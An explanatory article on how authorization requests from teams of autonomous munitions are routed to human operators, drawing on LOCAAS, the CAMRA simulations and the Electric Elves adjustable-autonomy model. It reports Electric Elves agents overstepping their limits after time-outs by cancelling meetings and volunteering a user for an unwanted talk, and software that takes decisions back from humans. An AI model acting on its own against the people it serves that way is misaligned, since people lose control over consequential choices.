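# Routing requests for permission to strike in teams of cooperative autonomous munitions

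## What a cooperative search munition is and why it asks before striking

A wide-area search munition is an expendable aircraft with a warhead that searches an area for targets and can attack what it finds. Several can work as a team, exchanging detections over a data link while software divides the searching and attacking among them. If a person must approve each strike, the team also needs a way to reach the operator, who has the authority to decide. The team sends the operator an authorization request, a message that asks them to approve or refuse a strike on one candidate target and includes the evidence for it.

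A team of munitions can produce requests faster than a few people can judge them. Routing is the process of deciding, by a person or software, which operator gets a request, when, in what order, and where it goes if nobody answers. These decisions matter because targets move and munitions can fly for only a limited time. A late approval can be worse than none, because the scene may have changed since the munition recorded it.

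Most of the experiments on this problem date from 2004 to 2012. They grew out of a weapon designed to strike without requesting permission, so there were no requests to route.

### A weapon designed to work alone

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was a US Air Force project contracted to Lockheed Martin. *Scaling up wide-area-search-munition teams* (Sycara and Scerri, 2009) counts it as the first wide-area search munition and describes the type as a cross between an unmanned aircraft and a munition. A small turbojet could power LOCAAS for up to 30 minutes. A laser radar scanned the ground, and automatic target recognition software picked out potential targets. The original version flew a preprogrammed search pattern until it located a target or ran out of fuel, without help from other munitions or a call to an operator.

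*Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*, a Federation of American Scientists page last updated in November 1999, gives a target price of about $30,000 per munition for a planned run of 12,000. An F-16 fighter would carry 16 and a B-2 bomber 192. Each munition could search 33 square nautical miles, or about 113 square kilometres, for mobile missile launchers, air defence systems and armour. These quantities matter to an operator only if the munitions must request permission to strike, because each one then becomes a source of messages.

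The scheme depended on the recognition software, and nobody would have been in a position to catch a mistake after the software had identified a target. According to FAS, the finished system was meant to distinguish between types of target and between targets and non-combatants. This was a design goal, written before the powered version had flown.

### What cooperation added

At the Air Force Institute of Technology, a graduate school in Ohio, Gillen modified a Lockheed Martin simulation so that munitions shared their detections (*Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search*, 2001). A decision rule determined whether each munition kept searching or joined an attack on something another had found. Cooperation helped most when the warhead was weak, and it helped a little when the software tended to miss real targets. It could not make up for a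 high rate of attacks on false targets, which are objects the recognition software wrongly classifies as targets. An earlier RAND study had reported clear gains from swarming, but Gillen points out that its battlefield contained nothing a munition could mistake for a target.

A year later Dunkel (2002), in *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, tested whether a second look would help. The simulation had eight munitions, stationary objects, perfect communications and no human operator. It ran in three modes:

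- With no cooperation, each munition attacked only what it had identified itself.
- With cooperative attack, any munition could attack anything that any of them had identified.
- With cooperative classification and attack, one or more munitions had to make further passes over an object before any of them could attack it.

Dunkel measured how treacherous a battlefield was by its false target attack rate, which is the number of potential false targets per square kilometre multiplied by the chance that a munition attacks one it encounters. Dunkel kept that chance at one in five and varied the density. The table gives the average number of real targets killed and of attacks on false targets per run, for a warhead that kills its target half the time.

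| False target attack rate (per km²) | No cooperation: kills / false attacks | Cooperative attack: kills / false attacks | Cooperative classification and attack: kills / false attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 / 0 | 1.93 / 0 | 1.89 / 0 |
| 0.005 | 1.79 / 1.28 | 1.49 / 0.88 | 1.76 / 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 1.65 / 2.35 | 1.32 / 1.65 | 1.85 / 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 1.39 / 3.72 | 0 / 0 | 1.78 / 0.41 |

When there are few false targets, taking a second look slightly reduces a team's effectiveness, because a munition that re-examines an object isn't searching new ground. As the rate of false targets rises, munitions working alone make a third fewer kills and nearly half of them strike things that aren't targets, while the results of a team that double-checks barely change.

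Cooperative attack without the second look did worst. Dunkel attributes this to too many munitions converging on too few objects, and to one munition's error drawing in the others. The second reason fits the numbers only loosely, since the table shows fewer false attacks with sharing than without it. The last row contains zeros because Dunkel tuned each mode by rewarding kills and penalizing false attacks, and at the highest rate the best available setting was to attack nothing.

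These figures come from a second round of runs. In the first round, cooperation did not increase kills. Dunkel blamed the scoring and changed it, along with the rule for choosing between search and attack. Kills also varied a lot from run to run, with standard deviations between about 0.7 and 1.05, so small differences in that column mean little. The drop in false attacks with cooperative classification is much larger and appeared in both rounds.

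The simulation may overstate the benefit of a second look, because it treated every look at an object as independent. If one look goes wrong one time in five, two independent looks both go wrong one time in 25. But a munition whose software mistakes a fuel truck for a missile launcher may well do so again on the next pass, and a second munition carries the same software. A person looking at the image also makes mistakes, but probably different ones, which seems to be the best technical argument for a human check.

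Another reason to ask before striking is the harm a mistake can do. Dunkel's first scoring formula, borrowed from Gillen, gave one point for a hit on a low-priority target and subtracted one for a hit on a non-target, so the two cancelled out. That works for counting wasted munitions, but it is hard to defend when the non-target is a bus with people in it. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, later distinguished mainly between weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected and weapons that can select targets themselves.

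### Bringing in an operator

By then the LOCAAS programme had moved towards human control. On 21 October 2005 a test vehicle flew over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida with an Air Force operator connected to it by satellite. According to the manufacturer's account in SpaceWar's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005), the operator used a map on a laptop to redirect the vehicle from its planned search to a moving target elsewhere on the range. Three simulated munitions searched alongside it and joined the mock attack when the operator cued them. Savage, O'Neal and Brown (2006) write in *Powered low cost autonomous attack system* that the test was meant to show the military use of a two-way link that lets one operator monitor and control several cooperating munitions.

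Besides redirecting the weapon, the operator could order it to break off or abort. An abort command is a veto, so a weapon subject only to that command carries on if the operator is busy. A weapon that must request authorization waits until somebody approves, which is more cautious but makes the operator's time the scarce resource.

Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* lists the programme as cancelled, but the system remained in use as a research model. *Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions* (Carretta, Warfield and Patzek, 2009) describes a test station at the Air Force Research Laboratory based on LOCAAS, and a concept in which munitions coordinate with human operators as well as with one another.

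Dunkel's settings allow a rough estimate of how many requests such a team would send. The estimate assumes a fighter's load of 16 munitions, each searching its 113 square kilometres once with no overlap, on the worst battlefield in the table. If each munition sends a request wherever Dunkel's would have attacked, the operators receive about 36 requests for false targets in half an hour, or one every 50 seconds, and at most 14 for real targets. The number is so high partly because a munition flies on after a refusal and can send more requests, whereas a false alarm would have used up one of Dunkel's munitions.

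If two independent looks had to agree before a request went out, the 36 would drop to about seven. So the second look is useful even when a person decides on each request, because it filters what reaches them. But it takes time, and some real targets will fail it.

### The life of a request

Suppose a munition with 14 minutes of fuel left passes over a vehicle that its software classifies as a missile launcher. A second munition makes a pass, and its software classifies the vehicle the same way. The team's software then compiles a request with an image, the vehicle's position, the classification and its confidence level, the time of the last look, and the munition that could carry out the strike. The request goes to the end of one operator's list.

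The software could also send the request to whichever operator is free, or move it to another operator if the first does not open it in time. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, proposed a software agent that moves around the group and either gets human input or makes the decision itself. If a strike needs a person's permission, the agent cannot make that decision itself.

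Decision time is the time an operator spends judging one request, from opening it to answering it. It excludes the time the request waits on the list. A request can wait four minutes and then take 30 seconds to judge. The distinction matters because a clearer image may shorten the judging, while another operator or a better ordering of the list shortens the wait.

All this has to fit inside the target window, the time for which a strike stays possible and the evidence for it stays valid. Either condition can fail first, and several things can go wrong while the request sits there:

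- The vehicle drives off or pulls in under trees. At 30 kilometres an hour it is two kilometres away after four minutes.
- Civilians arrive. The launcher is still a launcher and the munition can still reach it, but the image in front of the operator no longer shows who would be hurt. This may be the worst case, because nothing in the request itself gives the change away.
- Another munition reports the same object from a different angle, with a slightly different position. Now there are two requests for one vehicle. Two operators might give opposite answers, or both might approve and spend two munitions on it. Dunkel kept all targets stationary and noted that moving ones raise exactly this difficulty of working out whether a sighting is new.
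- Fuel runs down. On the 2005 flight the test vehicle covered more than 40 nautical miles in about 15 minutes, or roughly five kilometres a minute. A munition that keeps searching during a four-minute wait could be 20 kilometres away when the answer comes. One that circles overhead stays close, and the ground it should have covered goes unsearched.
- The evidence simply gets old. Even if nothing has moved, a six-minute-old image is a weaker basis for a strike than one from half a minute ago.

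The request can end in three ways. If the operator approves, the munition attacks, provided the window is still open. If the operator refuses, the munition does not strike, and the software should mark the object so that the next munition to pass over it does not send the same request. If nobody answers within the window, the request lapses and the munition does not strike.

No strike follows a refusal or a lapse, but a refusal means someone has made a judgement about the object, while a lapse means only that nobody got to the request in time. Software that treats the two alike will stop considering a launcher as a target even though no person has looked at it. Sending a new request after every lapse keeps the launcher under consideration, but it also lengthens the list of waiting requests that caused the lapse.

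How often requests lapse depends partly on utilization, the share of an operator's time spent on tasks. An operator who receives 40 requests an hour and takes 45 seconds over each is busy for half the hour. Requests can still wait, because they come in clumps, for instance when several munitions reach the same convoy. If five arrive together, the last waits three minutes before the operator opens it, a tenth of the longest flight a LOCAAS could make. Waits grow as the operator's idle time shrinks, and queueing theory has formulas for how quickly.

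## The Carnegie Mellon and Pittsburgh simulations of large munition teams

Military planners had in mind many more munitions than a fighter's load of 16. A RAND scenario from 2000 called for up to 1,000 unmanned aircraft, using LOCAAS, in a massed attack on mobile missile launchers. The Air Force sponsored a joint project at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh to work out how a few people could control teams that large.

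The project was called Cooperative Attack Munition Real Time Assessment (CAMRA). According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Cooperative Attack Munition Real Time Assessment*, the sponsors envisioned hundreds or even thousands of munitions flying in support of troops, controlled by a small number of operators. Carnegie Mellon was responsible for developing the coordination algorithms. The institute now lists the project as inactive.

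The group published its work on munition teams from 2004 to 2009. Any human approval step in these designs can't have come from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which was first issued in November 2012. The researchers had a practical reason for involving people. In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, a later paper on the same line of research, Sycara and Lewis argue that unmanned vehicles need an operator's judgement at crucial points, and that as teams grow this need soon exceeds what people can supply.

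### Two hundred munitions without a leader

Scerri, Liao and colleagues (2004), in *Coordinating very large groups of wide area search munitions*, simulated 200 munitions that found and destroyed ground targets in support of a manned aircraft. They gave the team what they call a "flat" organization, with decisions spread across its members, because a team directed by one munition could lose its commander at any moment. Munitions leave the team frequently, either by hitting something or by running out of fuel.

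They also found that key algorithms that work well for small teams fail in very large ones. Scerri (2004) explains in *Challenges in Building Very Large Teams* that earlier coordination software relied on accurate models of the team and its task, so each member needed good information about what the others were doing. The eight munitions in Dunkel's simulation form 28 pairs, while 200 munitions form 19,900. Each time one of the 200 changes its plans, the other 199 have outdated information until they receive an update, and by then another munition has probably changed its plans too.

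The new algorithms let each member act on partial knowledge and a probability of being right. Later claims about team size should be read with some care. *Scaling Teamwork to Very Large Teams* (Scerri, Xu and colleagues, 2004) reported teams at least ten times bigger than any previously published, and by December of that year Scerri was writing of teams several orders of magnitude larger. *Techniques and Directions for Building Very Large Agent Teams* (Scerri, Giampapa and Sycara, 2005) gives a more useful count of hundreds of agents in whole teams, and tens of thousands only in tests of specific behaviours.

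The researchers ran the full system together with a team of roughly 200 munitions. Scerri and colleagues present that run as an illustration that their approach to coordination is effective, and they don't mention human approval in their abstract. A simulated team can find and destroy targets with nobody answering requests, so the run is evidence about coordination and can't show how long operators would take to answer or how often they would be wrong.

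The sensing was also simulated. The rate of false targets mattered more than almost anything else in Dunkel's runs, and the designer of a simulation sets that rate. Setting it too low makes the team look more effective, and would also make an operator's list of requests shorter than it would be over a real battlefield.

### From a detection to a shared plan

Each munition in this kind of team has a proxy, a software module that handles teamwork for it. The munition's own software controls flight and sensing. The proxy contains nothing specific to munitions, and Scerri, Xu and colleagues ran the same proxies in two different domains to show this. Their proxy software, Machinetta, was meant for mixed teams of robots, software agents and people, so an operator can have a proxy too.

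Scerri and colleagues write that teams of this size needed new algorithms for sharing information, instantiating plans and allocating roles. A single detection involves all three, for example when a munition's recognition software classifies a vehicle as a missile launcher.

1. The munition's proxy now has a fact that no other proxy has. It sends the news to a few contacts, who may pass it on. The contacts form a small-world network, in which each member has few links but can reach any other member in a small number of steps. (Most people's acquaintances are like this.) The news can get to where it is useful without going to all 200.
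2. Some proxy that has the news starts a plan. It holds a general recipe for dealing with a target and fills in this launcher and this position. That is what "instantiating" a plan means.
3. The plan has roles that somebody must fill. One munition has to strike. Another might look at the result afterwards, and a third might relay messages. Lewis, Polvichai and colleagues (2006), in *Scaling-up Human Control for Large UAV Teams*, list reconnaissance, search, damage assessment and communications relay among the things a munition could do besides attack.
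4. The proxies hand each open role around the team until it reaches a munition that is suitable and free.
5. The munitions that take the roles become a subteam for this one launcher. They need accurate knowledge of each other, but not of the other 190-odd. When the job is over the subteam breaks up, and its surviving members can join others.

A small program that the researchers call a coordination agent handles each piece of this work. For example, one agent might manage a single open role.

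The second step is the weak point for an operator. There is no central list of plans, so two munitions that see the same launcher can each cause a plan to start. The team will detect the duplication only if news of both plans reaches the same proxy. If word of each plan reaches 20 of the 200 munitions at random, the chance that at least one munition receives word of both is roughly nine in ten. If word reaches only ten, the chance falls to about two in five. These figures are a rough illustration and don't come from the simulation, but they show the tradeoff in a probabilistic algorithm, where sending more messages reduces the number of duplicates but never eliminates them.

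Each undetected duplicate can waste a munition or, where strikes need approval, add a second request for the same vehicle to the approver's list.

### The human decision as a role

Since a plan is already a set of roles, a decision can be one of them. Scerri and colleagues presented this idea in September 2004 in a paper on adjustable autonomy, which means that either a person or the software can hold a given decision, depending on circumstances. In a conventional design, a single protocol contains all the decisions about how a team coordinates, and nothing outside it can access them. The 2004 design makes each decision a separate role, so the software can reason about who should make a decision before anyone makes it. The researchers call this meta-reasoning.

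In the launcher example, software could decide whether to start the plan, which munition should strike, and whether two reports describe the same vehicle, but a person might make some of these decisions better. If the meta-reasoning indicates that human input would be useful, a mobile agent carries the decision through the team to the operator's proxy. The decision then competes for the operator's attention with everything else on the screen.

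A strike approval fits this scheme awkwardly, partly because very few members can fill the role. Almost any munition with fuel can take an attack role, so an agent moving at random through the team will soon find one that can accept it. With two operators among 202 members, the same agent would need about 100 hand-offs on average to find an operator. The network therefore needs rough information about where the operators are, and the small-world method was intended partly for such targeted delivery.

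Deciding where in the plan to put the approval is also difficult. If the operator decides before any munition has taken the attack role, there may be no munition close enough to act when the answer arrives. If a munition takes the role first, the operator gets better information, because the request can include how long the strike will take and what else that munition could be doing. But the munition is then committed to a strike that may never happen, which makes slow answers much more harmful. Forty waiting requests would tie up a fifth of a 200-munition team.

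If an operator never answers, the mobile agent can fall back on deciding for itself. This is sensible when it is choosing between two munitions or merging two reports, because the team risks only a slightly worse choice. When an operator must approve every strike, the agent can't approve one itself, so it must keep trying, look for another operator or let the request lapse. The strategies for reassigning an unanswered decision came from Electric Elves, an earlier system built for office work.

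The design treats approval to strike as one task among many. This generality appeals to programmers because the same code delivers an attack role to a munition and a decision to a person. But a general mechanism treats a missing answer as a gap to fill by other means, so someone has to write an exception for strike approvals.

Scerri and colleagues describe their findings on a large number of aircraft and a small number of people as initial results.

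### Three kinds of command

The researchers also asked which kinds of work a person could do for a large team. Lewis, a Pittsburgh researcher, co-wrote the 2006 chapter and the 2009 article with Sycara and Scerri, both of which have "scaling up" in the title. Sycara and Lewis set out the theory that came from this work. They use a notation from computer science, O(n), which here means that effort grows in proportion to the number of vehicles, n.

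- O(1): one action commands any number of vehicles. The operator draws a region on a map and the team searches it, whether the team has five members or 500.
- O(n): each vehicle needs its own share of the operator's attention. Twice as many vehicles means twice the work. Sycara and Lewis name "approving targets" as an example.
- O(>n): the vehicles depend on each other, so effort grows faster than their number. If two robots push a box, correcting one disturbs the other, and the operator goes back and forth between them.

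The group's illustrations from aircraft control use FalconView, a military mapping program. The operator can mark out a search area on the map (O(1)), set waypoints for single aircraft (O(n)) or adjust several sets of waypoints so that aircraft attack at the same moment (O(>n)). These are all commands from the operator. A request sent to the operator needs a different kind of display, and the group's closest example comes from its work on rescue robots.

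Sycara and Lewis dropped O(>n) control because earlier experiments had suggested that people find it extremely difficult even with a few robots. O(1) control needs vehicles that can coordinate by themselves, and it limits the operator to commands that the team's designers foresaw. The load from O(n) tasks is predictable, and more operators can share it, because the tasks are independent.

Sixteen munitions on Dunkel's worst battlefield would send up to 50 requests for permission to strike in half an hour. At the same rate, 200 munitions would search an area somewhat larger than Wales and send up to 625 requests. At 45 seconds each, judging them would take nearly eight hours, so handling them all within the half hour would require 16 operators working without pause. Requiring two independent looks before each request would cut the requests to about 265 and the operators to seven. For RAND's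 1,000 aircraft, the numbers of requests and operators would be five times as large.

One-by-one approval works for hundreds of munitions if there are enough operators. With only a few operators, it fails, so the alternatives are to add operators, use fewer munitions, or stop requiring separate approval for each strike.

Approval itself is the most tempting task to change from O(n) to O(1), by letting an operator approve strikes on every launcher within a marked area in a single action. But the operator would be approving a category and a place without having seen any of the vehicles, and would be relying on the recognition software to identify which ones are launchers. That is a much bigger thing to agree to, and whether it still counts as a human decision to strike is partly a question of policy.

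Approving strikes is O(n) only if the strikes are independent. If a target needs two munitions arriving together, or two approved targets are competing for the same munition, the operator's answer to one request changes what the next answer should be. Approval could stay O(n) if the operator decided only whether an object is a legitimate target, and the software decided which munition attacks it and when.

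### Tests with real operators

The group's experiments with human participants used simulated rescue robots rather than munitions. The participants searched for victims in USARSim, a high-fidelity simulation of urban search and rescue.

Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009) tested a routing question directly in *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*. Their earlier experiments had found that people steering robots by waypoints were at or over their limit with 12 each. In the new study, pairs of operators had 24 robots. Some pairs divided them into two fixed groups of 12, and others shared all 24, which the researchers call the Call Center condition. The operators with fixed groups did marginally better, searching larger regions but not finding more victims.

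That is a little surprising, because a shared pool ought to keep one operator from sitting idle while another has too much to do. One possible explanation is that an operator who takes over an unfamiliar robot must first work out where it has been and what it was doing. An authorization request comes with its evidence, so the operator should have less to work out, and sharing might work better. But two operators with one list also have to avoid opening the same request. The experiment gives only a reason to test a shared list before adopting it.

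Sycara and Lewis report two other experiments on what the operator sees when several robots need help. The screen had small camera pictures from the robots along the top, a larger video feed, a map for marking victims, and a status list with a coloured tile for each robot. Green meant that the robot was working autonomously, and yellow meant that something was wrong, such as the robot being stuck in a corner. Their illustration shows eight robots.

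In the first experiment, showing operators which robots needed help improved performance. An open queue showed every robot in trouble and let the operator choose among them, while a first-in-first-out display showed only the robot that had waited longest. The open queue gave better results, even though every failure was alike and took the same time to repair, so the order should hardly have mattered. Perhaps operators with the full list could pick a moment or a robot that suited what they were already doing.

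The second experiment used four types of failure with different repair times, and added a display that put the quickest repair first. This rule, known as "shortest job first", is a well-known scheduling method for completing as many jobs as possible in a given time. The table compares the three displays.

| Measure | Better | Worse | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects wrongly marked as victims | Shortest job first, open queue | First in, first out | .012 |
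| Time to mark victims | Shortest job first, open queue | First in, first out | .061 |
| Robot failures repaired | Shortest job first, open queue | First in, first out | .057 |
| Victims missed | Shortest job first, first in first out | Open queue | .003 |

Two of the four p-values are above the usual .05 threshold, so the evidence that the order of requests affects speed is weak. The evidence on mistakes is stronger. The open queue was associated with more missed victims, perhaps because choosing from a list distracts the operator from the cameras. Shortest job first, which gives the operator no choice of request, was the only display in the better group on all four measures.

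These experiments measured two kinds of operator error, wrongly marking something and failing to mark it. The first resembles approving a false target. But the operators made these errors while searching for victims, and the requests on their list were about stuck robots. Nobody measured how often people answer a request wrongly. The time to mark a victim is a kind of delay, but it isn't the time a request waited. The simulated victims also didn't drive away during a delay, as a target might.

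That last difference could reverse the advice to take the shortest job first, which postpones whatever takes longest to judge. A stuck robot with a difficult fault just stays stuck a while longer. The slow strike requests, though, are probably those with unclear images or vehicles parked near houses, and they will lapse if they keep being moved to the back of the queue. That spares the houses, but the team would systematically drop the cases in which human judgement is most valuable, including some real launchers.

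### When the team has no plan

By about 2012 the researchers had become more doubtful about their approach to large teams and had retreated considerably from their ambitions of 2004. Machinetta coordinates by exchanging messages about roles, and Sycara and Lewis write that communication requirements make such systems prohibitively slow when there are many robots. They say that subteams can form and work well within a very large population, but that the population as a whole cannot be coordinated effectively. CAMRA was also meant for hostile environments, where an enemy could jam the data link and fewer messages would get through.

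The alternative was a swarm, in which coordination emerges from each vehicle following simple rules about its neighbours. Adding vehicles doesn't slow a swarm down, but designers fix its behaviour in advance, so people find it hard to influence once it is running.

Sycara and Lewis tested how far people could influence a robot swarm that had to collect information appearing at random places. The 32 participants came from the Pittsburgh university community, and the five simulated environments ranged from open ground to spaces full of obstacles and walls. Operators controlled the swarm by selection, drawing a box around robots and giving them a mode of behaviour, or by beacon, placing markers that affected any robot nearby. In open ground, an automatic algorithm written for the task did better than the human operators, but as the environments got more complex, operators using selection outperformed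 it.

That is encouraging for O(1) control, since people added something the algorithm lacked, but less so for strike approval. The 2004 design can include a human decision because the team makes an explicit plan for each target, and the plan can't go ahead while a required role is empty. A swarm that runs only on local rules makes no such plan. A designer who wanted each strike approved would have to give each munition a rule against attacking without an answer, and find another way to get its request to an operator.

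## The Electric Elves model of handing a decision to a person

Scerri and colleagues took their strategies for unanswered decisions from Electric Elves, a network of software assistants for a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each member had an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user to give talks and ordered lunch. Friday often had to choose between asking its user, who might not answer, and acting on a guess. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) models that choice mathematically.

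The most frequent and most difficult decision was whether a user would get to a meeting on time. The user generally knew, while Friday had only clues such as the user's location. But asking took time, and the other attendees might be waiting in the meeting room until the user answered.

### The five-minute rule

For each decision, the first version of Friday recorded a dozen facts, along with what the user wanted done and whether the user would let Friday make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program called C4.5 turned these records into two sets of rules, one for what to do and one for when to ask. When the rules required asking, Friday asked the user and waited indefinitely for a reply.

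The researchers then added a time limit. If the user didn't respond within five minutes, Friday acted by itself. Performance improved, but once the system was running around the clock it made some dramatic mistakes:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalized too far from its examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
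- Another Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a time-out.

The time limit prevented indefinite waiting, but it returned the decision to software that had little more information than it had five minutes earlier. The limit was also five minutes for both an informal chat and an appointment with the director, regardless of how much harm a wrong guess would do. The 50 delays had a different cause. Each was reasonable by itself, but the program chose it without planning for the next one.

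### Planning who decides and for how long

Scerri and colleagues replaced the rule with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of who holds a decision and for how long. The sequence can include actions that give the holder more time, such as postponing the meeting. It ends as soon as whoever holds the decision makes it.

The researchers write a strategy as a string of letters, with H for the human user, A for the agent and D for a delay. The five-minute rule is H(5)A. In HDA, the agent asks the user, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and eventually decides by itself.

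To compare strategies, the model calculates the expected utility (EU) of each one, which is the average value of its results:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt, for t from zero to infinity

- P(t) describes how likely a reply is at each moment. Adding it up from zero to t gives the chance of a reply by time t.
- Q(t) is the expected quality of a decision by whoever holds it at time t. It multiplies the chance of each outcome by the value of that outcome, so even a rare mistake lowers it a lot if the mistake is very costly.
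- W(t) is the cost of having no decision by time t. It rises or stays level until a deadline, after which further delay does no more harm.

The formula weights the value of a decision at each moment by the probability that a reply comes then. For H(5)A the calculation has two parts. The first covers replies from the user within five minutes. The second is the probability that the user stays silent for those five minutes, multiplied by the value of Friday's own decision at that point minus the cost of waiting. H(5)A does well when Friday's judgement is about as good as the user's, but very badly when the user's decision is worth ten times as much, as it might be for an important meeting.

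A delay changes the cost of waiting. If Friday postpones the meeting at time s by v minutes, at a fixed cost d, a decision at a later time t is worth:

Q(t) − W(s) − [W(t − v) − W(s − v)] − d

The team has incurred a cost of W(s) for the wait so far. After that, costs build up as they would have v minutes earlier. If Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the next five minutes of waiting add only as much cost as they would have 15 minutes before the start.

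In the model, the agent should take a decision back once the expected cost of waiting longer exceeds the difference in quality between the user's decision and its own. If costs rise at a steady rate and the user's chance of replying in the next minute never changes, an agent that was right to ask should leave the decision with the user indefinitely. Extending the time to reply helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because it makes little difference if the user would reply promptly or is absent.

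### Results from the office

Friday chose its strategies with a Markov decision process, a method of planning under uncertainty that lists the possible situations and looks ahead to find the best action in each. The version for meetings had 2,800 situations and put an infinite penalty on postponing a meeting a fourth time.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays without asking. None of the four dramatic mistakes happened again. This evidence is encouraging but informal, because the designers were among the users and nobody ran the old and new versions side by side. Some users also adapted to the software by arriving a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

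The researchers calculated the expected utility of four simple strategies. They estimated that users took an average of five minutes to reply at a workstation and an hour by Palm Pilot, a handheld computer. The table gives some of the results.

| Meeting and user | Agent decides | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then agent decides | Ask, postpone, then agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
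| Small meeting, active participant away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, passive participant in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, passive participant away from the department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The very large negative numbers come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, and nobody measured that penalty. The ranking of the strategies is more useful. Asking first and letting the agent decide if no answer comes is the best strategy, or very close to it, in every row. Friday's actual strategies generally followed this pattern, although it often postponed a meeting before asking.

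Scerri and colleagues also generated random teams with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In 70% of cases, the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control. When waiting did very little harm, the best strategy was usually to give the decision to the most capable member and leave it there. When the harm from waiting grew quickly, the best strategy was usually to give that member a brief chance and then take the decision back. Every random team included an agent that could answer instantly, though less well than anyone else, so the 70% figure may not hold for teams without one.

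In another test, the researchers varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting. As the penalty rose, Friday planned to ask a person more often at first, then less often. When the penalty was high, it acted alone even where its decisions were likely to be poor, because a slow reply would have been worse. That may be sensible for a meeting, but with strikes it would mean that the software takes over just when a launcher is about to drive away.

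### When software may not approve

The Electric Elves model can already represent a ban on software approving strikes, although the project had nothing to do with weapons. Users could forbid particular actions in particular situations. For example, some stopped their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime. The planner then avoided any plan that had a chance of breaking the constraint, however high its expected utility.

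Three of the four good strategies in the table end with the agent making the decision, and a ban on approval by the software removes that step. The only strategy left intact is to ask and wait indefinitely. The software can still find another operator, let the request lapse, or gain more time for a decision.

Scerri and colleagues count choosing not to act as an autonomous decision, so by their definition letting a request lapse is still a decision by the software. Under the ban, the agent can still take the final step, but only by refusing permission.

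If a designer also forbade lapses, so that a person judged every request, the planner in this model could never safely send one. Any operator might fail to answer before time ran out, and the software could then neither approve the strike nor let the request lapse. The planner would have to avoid any chance of reaching that point.

In the office model, a reply after the deadline still has some value because a meeting can start late. A strike request has no such grace period, so the software has to withdraw it when the target window closes.

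Getting more time for the decision is also harder. Colleagues can agree to move a meeting. A munition can circle to stay within reach, and another can take a fresh image, but neither can stop the vehicle from driving off.

### Two operators and one request

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of operator depends on the target window. Operator A is present 70% of the time, replies in one minute and is right 95% of the time. Operator B is always present, replies in two minutes and is right 80% of the time. An operator is right when they approve a strike on a real target or refuse one on a false target. The software can tell whether A is present only by asking.

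With a four-minute target window, sending the request only to A gives a correct answer in time in 66.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.95). Sending it only to B gives 80%. The best plan is to ask A and transfer the request to B if A has not answered after one minute. B then correctly answers 80% of the 30% of requests that A leaves unanswered, which adds 24 percentage points for a total of 90.5%.

If the window is only two and a half minutes, B's answer in that sequence comes at three minutes, which is too late. The sequence falls to 66.5%, and it is better to send the request straight to B. So the software needs an estimate of the target window before it chooses whom to ask first.

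An extra 30 seconds would bring the sequence back up to 90.5%. A munition flying five kilometres a minute would lose about two and a half kilometres of searching, and only when A was absent.

Scerri and colleagues left simultaneous requests out of their model because their office didn't need them. Asking both operators at once would give 90.5% in either window, if the software used A's answer whenever there was one. But even if the software withdrew B's request as soon as A answered, B would spend an average of 1.3 minutes on each request instead of 0.6, which matters when other requests are waiting.

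These percentages count a wrong answer and a lapse as equally bad. In the shorter window, asking only B gives wrong answers to 20% of requests, and none lapse. Asking A first gives wrong answers to only 3.5%, but 30% lapse. If a right answer scores one point, a lapse zero and a wrong answer minus one, asking A first scores 0.63 and asking only B scores 0.60, so asking A first now ranks higher.

If a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good, it would be better to let the request lapse than to send it to B, even in the longer window. The harm depends on the kind of mistake, since wrongly refusing a strike has about the same effect as a lapse, while wrongly approving one could kill civilians.

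### Testing the assumptions

The example assumes reply times are known exactly. Scerri and colleagues generally assumed that a user who hasn't replied yet is as likely to reply in the next minute as they were in the last one. The table applies that assumption to the two operators, keeping the same average times and ignoring any answer from A after the request moves to B.

| Plan | 4-minute window, fixed reply times | 2.5-minute window, fixed reply times | 4-minute window, variable reply times | 2.5-minute window, variable reply times |
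|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 66.5% | 66.5% | 65% | 61% |
| B only | 80% | 80% | 69% | 57% |
| A, then B after one minute | 90.5% | 66.5% | 77% | 66% |

With variable reply times, the sequence is best in both windows, and sending everything to B is the worst choice in the shorter one. Real operators are probably somewhere in between, since nobody can judge an image instantly. To choose a plan, the designers would need to know how much reply times vary as well as their average.

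The operators' accuracy is harder to know. Electric Elves treated any answer from a user as correct, which is reasonable for whether that user will attend a meeting, because the user decides that. But an operator can be wrong about whether a blurred shape is a launcher. Reliably distinguishing an operator who is right 95% of the time from one who is right 80% of the time would take roughly 75 test requests with known answers for each operator.

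With fixed reply times and the shorter window, B remains the better choice as long as B is right more than 66.5% of the time. But A becomes the better choice if A is present more than 84% of the time instead of 70%.

B's accuracy may also depend on why the request moved from A to B. If A has been studying an image for a minute and still can't decide, the case is probably difficult, and B is likely to do worse than usual on it.

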